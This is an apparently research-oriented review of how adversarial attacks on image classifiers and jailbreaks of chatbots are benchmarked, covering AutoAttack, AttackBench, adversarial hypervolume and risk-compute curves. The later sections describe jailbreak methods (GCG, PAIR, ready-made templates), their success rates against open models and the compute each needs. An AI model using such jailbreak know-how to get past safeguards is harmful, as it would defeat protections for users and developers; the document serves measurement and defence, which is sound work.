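AutoAttack is slow on robust models because it stops early only on images it has already successfully attacked. In 2020, Croce and colleagues needed 11.8 hours on one NVIDIA V100 GPU to test a model with 62.82% robust accuracy. By 2025, the top two CIFAR-10 models took 114.6 and 177.0 hours on the same type of GPU, according to *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* by Pan, Wu and colleagues.

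These hours are the time it takes to test a model on 10,000 images. A test of 114.6 hours averages about 41 seconds per image, and an attacker who can choose an easy image may need far less time to fool the model once. RobustBench limits the attacker's effort by fixing the attack, but its score doesn't show how much of that effort each success took.

Pan and colleagues propose a test that takes less computation, the Constraint Relaxation attack. Its search may temporarily exceed the cap on perturbation size, but the final image must respect it. They compared the attack with AutoAttack on 105 models from RobustBench, and it found more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on 95 of them, counting wins by any margin. On average, it used 38.3 times fewer runs of the classifier and 15.9 times fewer gradient computations.

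SDM is another candidate. Liu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against four kinds of adversarial training, and its average success rate was 0.25 points below AutoAttack's at 15–20% of the cost. AutoAttack did better in six of the eight comparisons, by at most 0.67 points. On Swin-L, the ImageNet transformer, SDM took 3.12 hours and AutoAttack 111.92, with success rates of 70.31% and 70.52%. (Liu and colleagues count images that the classifier already mislabelled as successes, so these rates are simply 100% minus robust accuracy.)

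A difference of a quarter of a point hardly matters to a designer testing whether a new idea works, but it matters more for a ranking, since only 0.61 points separate the first two CIFAR-10 entries. If testers switched to an attack that needs less compute, they would have to re-test the old entries too, or new models might look better only because they had faced a weaker attack. Testers with enough compute should combine attacks. When Liu and colleagues replaced APGD with SDM inside AutoAttack, the combined attack's success rate was 0.41 points higher than the original's.

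### Rebuilding published attacks on chatbots

Jailbreaks are harder to reproduce. Researchers often publish them as short prompts or programs, and the measured success rate depends on details such as how the model generates its answers, what counts as a refusal and which judge scores them. Two teams that implement the same paper can therefore get different rates without either making an obvious mistake.

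Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, address this by rebuilding published attacks as runnable code. A common library handles the steps that most evaluations share, such as querying the target and judging its answers, so they write new code only for what is specific to each attack. They report that their re-runs match the published results almost perfectly. They then run all the rebuilt attacks under one standard set-up.

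A re-run under the original conditions tests whether the new code does what the old code did. It can't show that the published rate was right, because a judge that counted harmless answers as successes the first time would do so again. A run under standard conditions makes the comparison between attacks fairer, but its results may legitimately differ from the published ones, for instance because it allows fewer tries per request.

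### What a reproducible entry must record

Each RobustBench entry has a short machine-readable record of the paper, the architecture, the dataset, the cap on perturbation size and whether the training used additional data. It also gives the robust accuracy that the designers originally reported next to AutoAttack's figure; for one 2020 model, these are 58% and 53.42%. It has no field for the computation spent on training or on the attack. For an entry that covers both robustness and the cost of attack, testers would need to record at least the following:

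- The code for the attack and the evaluation, with the versions of the libraries it uses.
- The model's weights or, for a commercial model, the dated version and the settings used. Providers can change a model without changing its public name, and then nobody can repeat the test.
- The random seeds, including those for training if the claim is about a training method rather than one model.
- The judge, meaning the exact program or model, its instructions and the threshold for success. If people did the judging, their instructions belong here too.
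- The budget and how much of it the attacker spent on each input or request, including failed attempts and any work done beforehand. With only the total, readers can't draw a success-budget curve.
- The raw outputs, so that others can apply a better judge later without paying for the attack again. Some successful jailbreaks are too dangerous to publish, but testers could share them privately, as RobustBench allows designers to do with weights.

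## AttackBench and adversarial hypervolume: scores based on a whole curve

RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 classifiers at a single perturbation size, 8/255. Real attackers may make larger or smaller changes, and a different classifier may come first at another size.

Suppose a tester runs two classifiers on ten images. An attacker can fool classifier A on all ten at a perturbation size of 10/255, but on none at smaller sizes. The same attacker can fool classifier B on four images at 5/255, but needs 20/255 for the other six.

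| Largest change allowed | Robust accuracy of A | Robust accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 100% | 100% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 60% |
| 12/255 | 0% | 60% |

A is more robust at 8/255 and B is more robust at 12/255, because their curves of robust accuracy against perturbation size cross at 10/255. Measuring the area under each curve avoids having to choose one size. This area equals the average change an attacker needs per image, which is 10/255 for A and 0.4 × 5/255 + 0.6 × 20/255 = 14/255 for B. B is more robust by this measure, but A is still the better choice for anyone confident that attackers will stay below 8/255.

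*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) proposed using the whole curve instead of a single point. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) showed that rankings could depend heavily on the chosen size of change and on how the tester measures distance. It recommended curves as the standard tool but warned that they take a lot of computation, because the tester has to find roughly the smallest change to each image that fools the classifier.

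Researchers use four measures of distance. ℓ∞ is the largest change to any one value, as in the RobustBench limit of 8/255. ℓ0 is the number of values changed, ℓ1 is the sum of the sizes of the changes, and ℓ2 is the straight-line distance between the two images.

Curves of real classifiers also cross. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, July 2026) compared 20 CIFAR-10 defences and ten ImageNet defences. At the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5, AutoAttack left a network by Wang and colleagues with 71.1% robust accuracy and one by Maini and colleagues with 58.9%. At larger limits, Maini's network was ahead. As the ℓ2 limit varied, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. Some of these moves may not matter much, because at very large limits nearly every defence is close to 0% robust accuracy and tiny differences decide the order.

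### How AttackBench scores an attack

A curve, like a single score, can be misleading if the attack used to produce it is weak. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025), presented at the AAAI conference, therefore ranks attacks rather than classifiers. Papers that introduce new attacks usually report that they beat earlier ones, but these results are hard to compare because the papers use different models, software and amounts of computation.

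AttackBench works as follows:

1. It gives every attack the same budget of 2,000 passes through the classifier per image. A forward pass computes the classifier's output, and a backward pass computes the gradient. An attack that uses one of each per step can take 1,000 steps.
2. For each image x, it records d(x), the smallest change with which the attack fooled the classifier. If the classifier already mislabels the unaltered image, d(x) is 0.
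3. It draws the attack's curve ρ(ε), the share of images for which d(x) is greater than ε.
4. It takes the smallest d(x) that any attack found for each image, and draws a curve from these. This is the curve of an imaginary best attack.
5. It measures the area under each curve and compares each attack with the best one.

AttackBench counts passes with a wrapper around the classifier. Counting steps would be less fair, because some attacks make several passes per step or restart from several random points. According to the extended version of *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), once an attack has used its budget, the wrapper returns the correct label and a zero gradient, so the attack keeps running but gets no more information. The wrapper also saves the best altered image so far, since some attack programs return their last attempt even if an earlier one was better.

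Some attacks look for any successful change within a given limit, rather than the smallest one. For these, AttackBench doubles the limit after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one limit that fails and one that succeeds, and then narrows the gap between them. It allows ten such searches, which share the 2,000 passes.

The area under an attack's curve is

area = ∫ ρ(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to ε₀

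where ε₀ is the size at which the best attack has fooled the classifier on every image. A smaller area means a stronger attack. If c is the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images, an attack that never succeeds within this range leaves an area of c × ε₀. The optimality index is the share of the possible reduction that the attack achieves:

optimality = (c × ε₀ − area of this attack) ÷ (c × ε₀ − area of the best attack)

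The index is 100% for an attack that matches the best known result on every image and 0% for one that never succeeds below ε₀. AttackBench ranks attacks by their global score, which is the average of this index over several classifiers.

Here is an example with two attacks and five images, one of which the classifier already mislabels. Each entry is the smallest change to the image that made the attack succeed, in units of 1/255.

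| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Best of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| 5 (already mislabelled) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best attack fools the classifier on every image at 8, so ε₀ is 8. Accuracy on unaltered images, c, is 80%, so c × ε₀ is 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. Each area is the average of a column, with any entry above 8 counted as 8. The areas are 4.8 for A, 4.4 for B and 4.0 for the best attack. A's optimality is (6.4 − 4.8) ÷ (6.4 − 4.0), or 67%, and B's is (6.4 − 4.4) ÷ (6.4 − 4.0), or 83%.

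### Results for 102 implementations

Cinà and colleagues tested 20 attacks in 102 implementations, which they took from six public software libraries and from the original researchers' code. The targets were five CIFAR-10 classifiers, with all 10,000 test images, and four ImageNet classifiers, with 5,000 images. (They report 815 experiments, but their counts for the two datasets add up to 650.) These attacks had the highest global optimality:

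| Distance | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | σ-zero, 99.8% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 98.0% |
| ℓ2 | DDN and APGD, 92.9% | DDN, 98.6% |
| ℓ∞ | APGDt, 97.6% | APGDt, 99.2% |

APGDt is a version of APGD, the gradient attack in AutoAttack. It targets several wrong labels in turn and keeps the best result. No attack reached 100%, so even the top-ranked ones missed smaller changes that another attack found.

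The choice of software often mattered more than the choice of attack. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original code for APGD scored 90.9%, while the version in the ART library scored 26%. ART's version starts from five random points by default instead of one, so it used up its passes before it had tried small changes. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, one library's version of APGD scored 97% and the original code only 39.1%. These two programs had different default objectives. AttackBench runs every program with its default settings, so a low score may reflect unsuitable defaults rather than faulty code. A tester who uses those defaults will still overestimate a classifier's robustness. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) advise checking an implementation before relying on it.

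AttackBench lists runtime next to optimality but does not combine them. The five best attacks on ImageNet under ℓ1 show why that is useful:

| Attack | Optimality | Forward and backward passes | Runtime in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | 98.0% | 1,366 | 1,086 |
| PDPGD | 97.3% | 1,998 | 339 |
| APGDt | 94.8% | 1,117 | 990 |
| ALMA | 92.5% | 1,946 | 359 |
| EAD | 90.7% | 609 | 78 |

An attack is on the Pareto frontier if no other attack does better on one measure without doing worse on another. When one measure is optimality, the attacks on the frontier depend on whether the other is runtime or number of passes. APGD and EAD are on the frontier in both cases, while PDPGD is on it only for runtime and APGDt only for passes. PDPGD is not on the frontier for passes because APGD scored higher with fewer passes, even though APGD took three times as long.

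Runtime also depends on the hardware and software. When Cinà and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images in batches of 128 under ℓ∞, APGD took 712 seconds and PGD, a simpler gradient attack, took 282. When they attacked one image at a time, both took 10.0 seconds, so much of the gap probably came from how the programs handle batches.

The optimality index itself does not account for how early an attack finishes. An attack that needs 600 passes scores the same as one that needs 2,000 if both find equally small changes. The area measures how much an attacker must alter the image. To measure how hard the alteration is to find, one would put computation on the horizontal axis, as risk-compute curves do.

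### Best in the pool

The "best" attack in the formula is only the best combination of the attacks tested so far. When someone submits a new attack, AttackBench updates the best curve and recalculates every score from stored results, which saves the compute of rerunning the old attacks. An existing attack's score can therefore change after a new submission, even if the attack itself stays the same.

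In the five-image example, suppose a third attack, C, needs changes of 3, 6, 5 and 5 on the first four images. The best results are now 2, 4, 5 and 5, so ε₀ falls from 8 to 5, and anything above 5 counts as 5. The areas become 3.4 for A, 3.6 for B and 3.2 for the best attack, while c × ε₀ is 4.0. A's score rises from 67% to 75% and B's falls from 83% to 50%, so A now ranks above B. C also scores only 50%, although its changes are the smallest on average, because its advantage was on the third and fourth images, where any larger change now counts as 5. Such reversals should be rarer with thousands of images, but the formula still allows them.

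A single very robust image can also bring all the scores closer together. If A and B both needed 40/255 on image 4 and their results on the other images stayed the same, ε₀ would be 40, and their scores would be 96% and 98% instead of 67% and 83%. A gap of one or two points may therefore hide a large difference on typical images.

A high score doesn't prove that an attack is close to the true minimum, because all the attacks in the pool may share a weakness. AttackBench contains only gradient-based attacks, but the gradient-free Square Attack fooled one of its CIFAR-10 targets, the defence by Xiao and colleagues, far more often than gradient attacks did. The best curve in AttackBench may therefore be far too high for that target.

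### Dividing one budget among several attacks

AttackBench gives each attack its own budget and scores it separately. Since different attacks work best on different images, a tester might do better by running several and keeping the smallest change found for each image. The tester would then have to decide how to divide a fixed number of passes among the attacks.

Scionis and colleagues do this with a greedy procedure. They start with no attacks and consider every way to give one attack more passes, in steps of 100. They choose the option that adds the most optimality per additional pass, and repeat until the budget is used up. The options include random restarts and runs targeted at a particular wrong label. Each run is limited to 1,000 passes, and the total budget is 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image. Under ℓ∞, for example, the 4,000-pass combination gives 800 passes to an attack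 called FMN and 3,200 to two versions of APGD, more than half of them for restarts.

They chose the combinations using 17 defences and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images each. The table compares them with AutoAttack:

| Distance | Average optimality with 4,000 passes | Average optimality with 12,000 passes | At least as good as AutoAttack over the whole curve (12,000 passes) | At least as good at the usual size (12,000 passes) |
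|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.83% | 98.94% | 13 of 13 defences | 10 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 98.83% | 99.56% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.29% | 99.57% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The whole-curve comparison may favour the new combinations. AutoAttack tests only one perturbation size at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten sizes and joined the points with straight lines. They also took the best curve from their own pool of attacks.

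At the usual ℓ∞ size, AutoAttack was stronger than the new combinations on eight of the 13 defences and lowered robust accuracy by 0.2 percentage points more on average. It also used fewer passes, 192 to 6,691 per image, because it stops once it succeeds. A tester who needs only robust accuracy at that size has little reason to switch from AutoAttack. The new combinations are more useful to someone who wants the whole curve, since a single run produces it. At the usual ℓ2 size, they lowered robust accuracy by 1.5 points more than AutoAttack on average.

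The 12,000 passes don't include the computation used to choose the combination. To choose it, Scionis and colleagues first had to run every attack on the reference defences. They also acknowledge that their pool, like AttackBench's, has no gradient-free attacks.

*Adversarial Frontiers* also ranks defences. For each image, it finds the defence that required the largest change, and draws a curve from these largest values. This is the curve of an imaginary best defence. The Defense Optimality Index is

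area under this defence's curve ÷ area under the best defence's curve

The index can rank defences differently from robust accuracy at the usual perturbation size. Under ℓ2, Maini's network scores 60.4% and Wang's 59.5%, although Wang's is 12 points ahead in robust accuracy at the usual size. Under ℓ∞, a network by Gowal and colleagues scores highest, with 87.7%, and one by Cui and colleagues scores 83.8%. But at 8/255, Cui's network has slightly higher robust accuracy, 67.9% against 66.7%.

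With the index, testers no longer have to choose a perturbation size, but they still have to choose a distance. Gowal's network ranks first of 20 under ℓ∞ but 16th under ℓ2. The index also depends on which other defences are in the comparison, so Scionis and colleagues published a fixed reference set.

They suggest a way to save computation when comparing a new defence with an old one. More passes can only lower a defence's curve, so if the new defence's curve after 4,000 passes is below the old one's after 12,000, the tester can reject the new defence and skip the remaining 8,000 passes. This is safe if the 12,000-pass test is the standard, but a stronger attack might lower the old defence's curve too.

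### Adversarial hypervolume

The curves so far record only whether the label is right. Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, also consider how confident the classifier is. They define the margin as the probability the classifier gives to the correct label minus the highest probability it gives to any other. If the classifier gives "cat" 70% and "dog" 20%, the margin for a picture of a cat is 0.5. They count negative margins, which mean the label is wrong, as zero.

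For each image, they run an attack at ten evenly spaced perturbation sizes, up to 8/255 for ℓ∞ or 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10. The attack tries to make the margin as small as possible at each size. The results form a Pareto frontier for the attacker, who would like both a small change and a small margin. "Hypervolume" is a general term for the size of the region between such a frontier and a reference point. With only two quantities it is an area, and Guo and colleagues place the reference point at zero change and zero margin. If F(z) is the smallest margin at size z, and they rescale the range of sizes to length 1, then

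hypervolume = [F(ε/10) + F(2ε/10) + … + F(ε)] ÷ 10

The adversarial hypervolume is the average of this value over the test images. A higher average means the classifier stays more confident in the correct label as the changes to the images grow. If every positive margin counted as 1, the result would be roughly the area under the robust accuracy curve up to ε.

Hypervolume can distinguish between classifiers with equal robust accuracy. Suppose that, at four perturbation sizes instead of ten, one classifier has margins of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0, and another has margins of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Both label the image correctly at the first three sizes and wrongly at the fourth, but their hypervolumes are 0.575 and 0.15. In Guo and colleagues' ℓ2 tests on CIFAR-10, two networks of the same design had nearly the same robust accuracy, 76.28% and 76.34%, but their hypervolumes were 0.7250 and 0.5889.

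The difference may not make the first network safer, because a designer can make a classifier more confident without changing any of its labels. For example, a classifier might give two categories probabilities of 60% and 40%, a margin of 0.2. Doubling the raw scores from which it computes these probabilities changes them to 69% and 31% and raises the margin to 0.38. The classifier makes the same mistakes as before, but its hypervolume is higher.

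Guo and colleagues saw something similar in their own tests. When they left the synthetic images out of one network's training, its robust accuracy under ℓ∞ fell from 54.70% to 40.84%, but its hypervolume rose from 0.4622 to 0.5626. They suggest that the network had become overconfident, and conclude that testers need both measures. When they compressed images before an undefended network labelled them, robust accuracy rose from 0% to 3.19%, but hypervolume fell from 0.0611 to 0.0001.

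The ranking also depends on where the range ends. Suppose classifier P has a margin of 0.9 up to 4/255 and none beyond, while Q has a margin of 0.4 all the way to 12/255. With measurements every 2/255, their hypervolumes are:

| End of the range | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 8/255 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 12/255 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Q wins only if the range extends far enough, so a tester who uses hypervolume still has to choose a maximum perturbation size. Moving the reference point can also change the winner. If only the part of the margin above 0.4 counted, Q would score zero for every range, and P would win even at 12/255. Lowering the reference margin below zero would add the same amount to every score and leave the ranking unchanged, unless negative margins also began to count. In that case, a narrowly wrong classifier would score higher than a confidently wrong one.

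A weak attack makes hypervolume too high, just as it does robust accuracy. For an ImageNet network by Wong and colleagues, Guo and colleagues report 49.55% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 4/255 after a 20-step gradient attack. Scionis and colleagues tested the same network at the same size with AutoAttack and found 27.7%. The two tests used different images, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 22 points. The attack used for the ImageNet hypervolumes probably missed many adversarial examples, which would make those values too high as well.

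## Risk-compute curves: attack success against computation

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi et al., June 2026) plots the success of attacks on chatbots against the computation the attacker has used. AttackBench's curves show how far an attacker had to alter an image, but attacks on chatbots have no such distance to plot.

### Counting the computation

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a model uses each of its parameters (the learned weights) in roughly one multiplication and one addition. A forward pass therefore costs about

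FLOPs = 2 × parameters × tokens

A model with 8 billion parameters uses 16 billion FLOPs per token, so a request and reply totaling 500 tokens take 8 trillion FLOPs, or 8 TFLOPs. Ehghaghi and colleagues add up the FLOPs used by the target, the judge and any helper model over all attempts until the first success.

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) had already counted computation in much the same way, including that of helper and judge models. It counted a backward pass as twice the computation of a forward pass.

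Counting FLOPs is useful because a step of one attack can require far more computation than a step of another. Against a model with no safety training, which was vulnerable to every attack, a gradient-based attack used more than six times as much computation as ready-made templates to reach 50% success. A test that allowed each attack ten steps would treat the two as requiring equal computation.

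### From attempts to a curve

Suppose a tester has ten requests, allows four attempts at each, and spends 10 TFLOPs per attempt. The attack succeeds on three requests at the first attempt, two at the second and one at the third, and never on the other four. The tester stops working on a request once it has succeeded, so the average cost grows more slowly with each round:

| Round | Requests still under attack | Average computation so far | Success so far |
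|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 TFLOPs | 30% |
| 2 | 7 | 17 TFLOPs | 50% |
| 3 | 5 | 22 TFLOPs | 60% |
| 4 | 4 | 26 TFLOPs | 60% |

The risk-compute curve is a success-budget curve with computation as the budget. It plots attack success (the last column) against computation (the column before it). Ehghaghi and colleagues summarise the curve with two numbers.

One measure taken from a risk-compute curve is the computation an attack needs to reach 50% success, which is 17 TFLOPs in this case. If an attack never reaches 50%, the required computation is recorded as infinite. Calling the result censored would be safer, since a longer test might have reached 50%.

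They call the second number average efficiency and define it as the area under the curve divided by the largest amount of computation, which gives the average height of the curve. If straight lines join the points, starting from zero, the area in the example is 9.45 and the average efficiency is 9.45 ÷ 26, or 0.36. A higher value means the attack succeeded earlier or more often.

### Ten models and three attacks

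Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten open models with up to ten steps per request, and repeated everything with ten random seeds. They used 200 requests from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench, a similar collection. The three attacks were:

- GCG, which uses the target's gradient and therefore needs its weights.
- PAIR, in which a helper model rewords the request after each refusal.
- JailBroken, which tries a fixed set of ready-made templates.

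The table gives the computation, in TFLOPs, needed for 50% success in their JailbreakBench results, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets. The tenth model, Qwen3-8B, is missing because they attacked it only indirectly.

| Target | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, before tuning | 60.0 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.0 (100%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, first tuning stage | not reached (34%) | not reached (40%) | 51.8 (51%) |
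| Tulu 3 8B, second stage | 482.9 (58%) | 88.6 (74%) | 37.1 (73%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, third stage | 494.1 (58%) | 83.4 (78%) | 27.3 (88%) |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 24.3 (98%) | 18.2 (99%) | 8.5 (100%) |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 196.6 (79%) | 36.7 (96%) | 14.9 (96%) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 482.0 (67%) | 48.3 (94%) | 23.2 (93%) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | not reached (28%) | 37.6 (96%) | 24.2 (83%) |
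| Qwen3, 4 billion, with safety training | 233.3 (63%) | 59.1 (74%) | 29.4 (84%) |

Even the largest of these amounts of computation, 494 TFLOPs, would take an NVIDIA H100 GPU only about half a second at its peak speed of about 1,000 TFLOPs per second. A 20-fold difference between two such amounts would hardly deter anyone who already has the hardware, though it might matter to someone running the attack on thousands of requests.

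Templates took the least compute to reach 50% success for every model in the table. But ten steps is a very short run for GCG, which ran for 500 steps per request in the comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised. The table therefore shows that GCG uses a lot of compute at the start, but not how often it would eventually succeed.

Tulu 3 is a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. During tuning, the model first imitates example answers, then learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally earns rewards for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. The model was most robust after the first of these three stages. After the third, templates needed about half as much computation to reach a 50% success rate, and their final success rate had risen from 51% to 88%.

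Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference pairs contained too few attacks and that the third stage rewarded correct answers without rewarding careful refusals, but they did not test either explanation. They also report that attacking the third-stage model with GCG takes notably more compute than attacking the second-stage model, at 494.1 TFLOPs against 482.9. Each figure has a margin of error of more than 20 TFLOPs, so the results don't establish a real difference.

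Safety training had mixed effects on Qwen3-4B. On HarmBench, it raised the computation required for template attacks to reach 50% success from 21.2 to 24.5 TFLOPs, but barely changed their final success rate. GCG's success rate, however, rose from 36% to 67%. With PAIR, the two curves crossed, so the model without safety training was more robust at low budgets and less robust at high ones.

Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the GCG result probably arose because the safety training used attacks in ordinary language, while GCG produces strings that no person would write. This is plausible, and the JailbreakBench results show the same reversal. Having people check the replies would still be useful, because the judge's instructions barely allow for a safe answer that isn't a refusal. If safety training changed how the model declines a request, it may also have changed the judge's error rate.

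The computation needed also depended on the type of harm. Against the safety-trained model, templates needed about five times as much computation to reach 50% success on harassment as on cybercrime. For cybercrime and illegal activities, attacks were more efficient on average against this model than against the one without safety training. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that the training data covered some harms much better than others. The requests in one category may also be milder than those in another, as with Chu and colleagues' test requests.

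The two benchmarks ranked the models in nearly the same order under each attack. JailbreakBench took some of its requests from HarmBench, so this agreement is weaker evidence for the ranking than agreement between independent benchmarks would be.

### Recomputing an entry

One can check the accounting with the template result for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which is 8.5 TFLOPs. The target has half a billion parameters, so it uses 0.001 TFLOPs per token. A long request and reply totaling 600 tokens uses only 0.6 TFLOPs.

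The judge was Llama-3.1-8B, which uses 0.016 TFLOPs per token. Its input is about 250 tokens of instructions, up to 1,000 characters of the request and up to 1,500 characters of the reply, and its output is at most 64 tokens. Judging a short refusal of a short request therefore takes about 300 tokens, or 5 TFLOPs, and judging a long reply to a long template takes nearly 900 tokens, or 14 TFLOPs.

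An attempt should thus take between 5 and 15 TFLOPs. Nearly every request succeeded within ten attempts, so the attack should reach 50% success after little more than one attempt on average. The published 8.5 TFLOPs fits this estimate, though reproducing it exactly would require knowing the length of every reply.

In this entry, the judge does at least nine-tenths of the computation and the target does almost none. An attacker who read the replies instead of running a judge would use less than 1 TFLOP per attempt. If the testers had used a judge with 70 billion parameters, the published compute figure would have been about nine times higher, although the target would have been no harder to attack.

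Including the judge's computation is reasonable, since an automated attack needs a signal to stop. But when the target model is small, the published figure depends mostly on which judge the tester chose. Reporting each model's computation separately would solve this.

The judge also makes mistakes that affect the success rate. An appendix to *Risk Under Pressure* follows one PAIR attack that began as a request for help downloading pirated files undetected. After nine rewordings by the helper model, the request was about how to share open-source software. The target explained how to do so and advised against sharing copyrighted material, and the judge counted this as a success. The judge was given only the reworded request, so it couldn't detect that the attack had drifted from its goal. This problem is specific to attacks that reword the request, and it may make PAIR look stronger than it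 is.

### Why larger models cost more to attack

On HarmBench, GCG needed 20 times as much computation to reach 50% success against the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters as against the one with 0.5 billion. Templates needed only 2.8 times as much, 22.8 TFLOPs compared with 8.2. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger models are more resistant to GCG but gain little protection against templates.

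Part of both increases comes from the larger model's size rather than its resistance to attack. Each forward pass through the larger model takes about 15 times as much compute, so an attack would use more compute even if it needed the same number of steps.

We can roughly estimate how much the number of steps changed from the final success rates if we assume that each step has the same chance p of success. GCG's success rate after ten steps fell from 99% to 73%, so p fell from about 37% to 12%, and GCG needed about three times as many steps on average. The rest of the 20-fold increase, a factor of six or seven, came from each step taking more computation.

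For templates, the success rate fell from 99% to 94%, so p fell from about 37% to 25%. Templates needed about 1.5 times as many steps, and each step took nearly twice as much compute. In both cases, compute per step grew by a smaller factor than model size, largely because the judge stayed the same size.

The larger model was therefore more resistant to both attacks, and more so to GCG, but the difference between the attacks is much smaller than the gap between 20-fold and 2.8-fold. The estimate is crude because requests differ in difficulty and each GCG step builds on the last. Ehghaghi and colleagues could replace it with an exact figure by publishing the number of steps to 50% success alongside the computation.

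*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) instead expresses the attacker's computation as a share of the computation used to train the target. If two models were trained on the same amount of text, the one 15 times as large took about 15 times as much computation to train, so the 20-fold increase would shrink to about 1.3-fold on this scale. This correction would be too strong here, because it assumes that all of the attack's computation grows with the target, and the judge's computation did not. The study found that attack success rises smoothly with the attacker's computation, and that model size alone doesn't guarantee robustness.

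The right correction depends on what the reader wants to know. An attacker who runs the model on rented hardware pays for the more expensive steps, so the uncorrected cost is a fair estimate of the expense. A developer who wants to know whether a larger model has learned to refuse better should look at the number of steps.

### What average efficiency measures

Ehghaghi and colleagues define average efficiency as the area divided by computation. The area is itself a success rate multiplied by computation, so average efficiency should have no unit, yet their tables report it in risk per TFLOP. The appendices repeat this unit without a formula, but we can infer roughly what they computed from the published numbers.

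For GCG against the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the JailbreakBench table lists an average efficiency of 0.0234. The attack reached 50% success at 24.3 TFLOPs and finished at 98%. The average height of such a curve would normally be several tens of per cent, far above 2.34%, so the listed value must be something other than the average height.

Dividing the success rate by the computation gives the right unit and plausible values. In the ten-request example, the result would be 0.6 ÷ 26, or 0.023 per TFLOP, instead of 0.36. For templates against the untuned Tulu 3 model, the published value is 0.0549. With a success rate of 100%, that would mean one success per 18 TFLOPs, which is enough for models with 8 billion parameters to process about 1,100 tokens. A single attempt, with a reply of a few hundred tokens and a judge to read it, should take about that much computation. The exact formula may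 differ. For instance, it may average this ratio over several points on the curve.

If that is right, average efficiency adds little to the first measure. Dividing 0.5 by the computation needed for 50% success gives a success rate per TFLOP. In all 24 JailbreakBench cases where the attack reached 50%, the published average efficiency is within 20% of this value. The two values are close because the curves are nearly straight. When every step takes the same amount of computation and has the same chance of success, the success rate is proportional to the average computation.

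When an attack doesn't reach 50% success, average efficiency is more useful than the compute needed to reach 50%. Against Tulu 3 after its first tuning stage, neither GCG nor PAIR reached 50%, so that compute is infinite for both, but on HarmBench PAIR was about seven times as efficient.

Average efficiency can mislead when attacks use little compute. Ehghaghi and colleagues used GCG to prepare attacks on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and then sent them to Qwen3-8B, as an attacker without access to the target's weights might do. On JailbreakBench, these transferred attacks succeeded on only 6% of requests, while GCG run directly on Qwen3-4B succeeded on 28%. Yet the transferred attacks used so little compute that their average efficiency was three times as high (0.0018 against 0.0006), which makes Qwen3-8B look less robust than Qwen3-4B.

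### What FLOPs leave out

Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that the same number of FLOPs can take very different amounts of time, depending on memory speed and how much of the work can run in parallel. They also did not try adaptive attacks, which would probably have succeeded with less compute. They counted every success equally, however harmful the answer. Their largest target had about 8 billion parameters, and outsiders can't apply the formula to commercial models of unknown size.

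The curves also omit work done before the test. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model* points out that an attacker who copies a jailbreak from a list uses zero FLOPs to find it, however much work went into creating it. Similarly, the compute figures for templates in *Risk Under Pressure* include trying the templates but not inventing them. These figures are correct for an attacker who copies a known jailbreak, but too low for one who has to find a new jailbreak after the developer has blocked the old ones.

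The 2023 template attack still succeeded on 83% of JailbreakBench requests against Qwen3-4B, a model from 2025. This offers little support for the 2024 study's argument that ready-made templates are of limited value to attackers because developers will probably patch them in newer models.

### How success grows with computation

If success follows a predictable curve, testers can run a short test and estimate what a richer attacker would achieve. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, compared four kinds of attack on a common FLOPs axis: optimisation, repeated rewording by a model, sampling many candidates and keeping the best, and genetic search. They fitted a saturating exponential to the results, a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. It can take the form

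success = A × (1 − e^(−C/τ))

where C is the computation, A is the highest success the attack can reach, and τ sets how quickly it gets there. If A is 60% and τ is 100 TFLOPs, success is 38% after 100 TFLOPs, 52% after 200 and 59% after 400. The attack reaches 50% at 179 TFLOPs. If A were 45%, it would never reach 50%, however much the attacker spent.

Wang and colleagues found that attacks based on rewording tended to use computation most efficiently, which agrees with PAIR and templates needing less computation than GCG. To find out why, they started both kinds of attack from the same prompt and found that the rewording attacks' next change improved it more. Misinformation was typically easier to elicit than other harms.

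The reliability of the fitted ceiling A depends on the range of budgets tested, because a curve can look flat after ten steps and still rise over the next thousand. Ehghaghi and colleagues, for example, tested transferred attacks for only ten steps. Success levelled off below 50%, and they concluded that no budget would have been enough to reach 50%.

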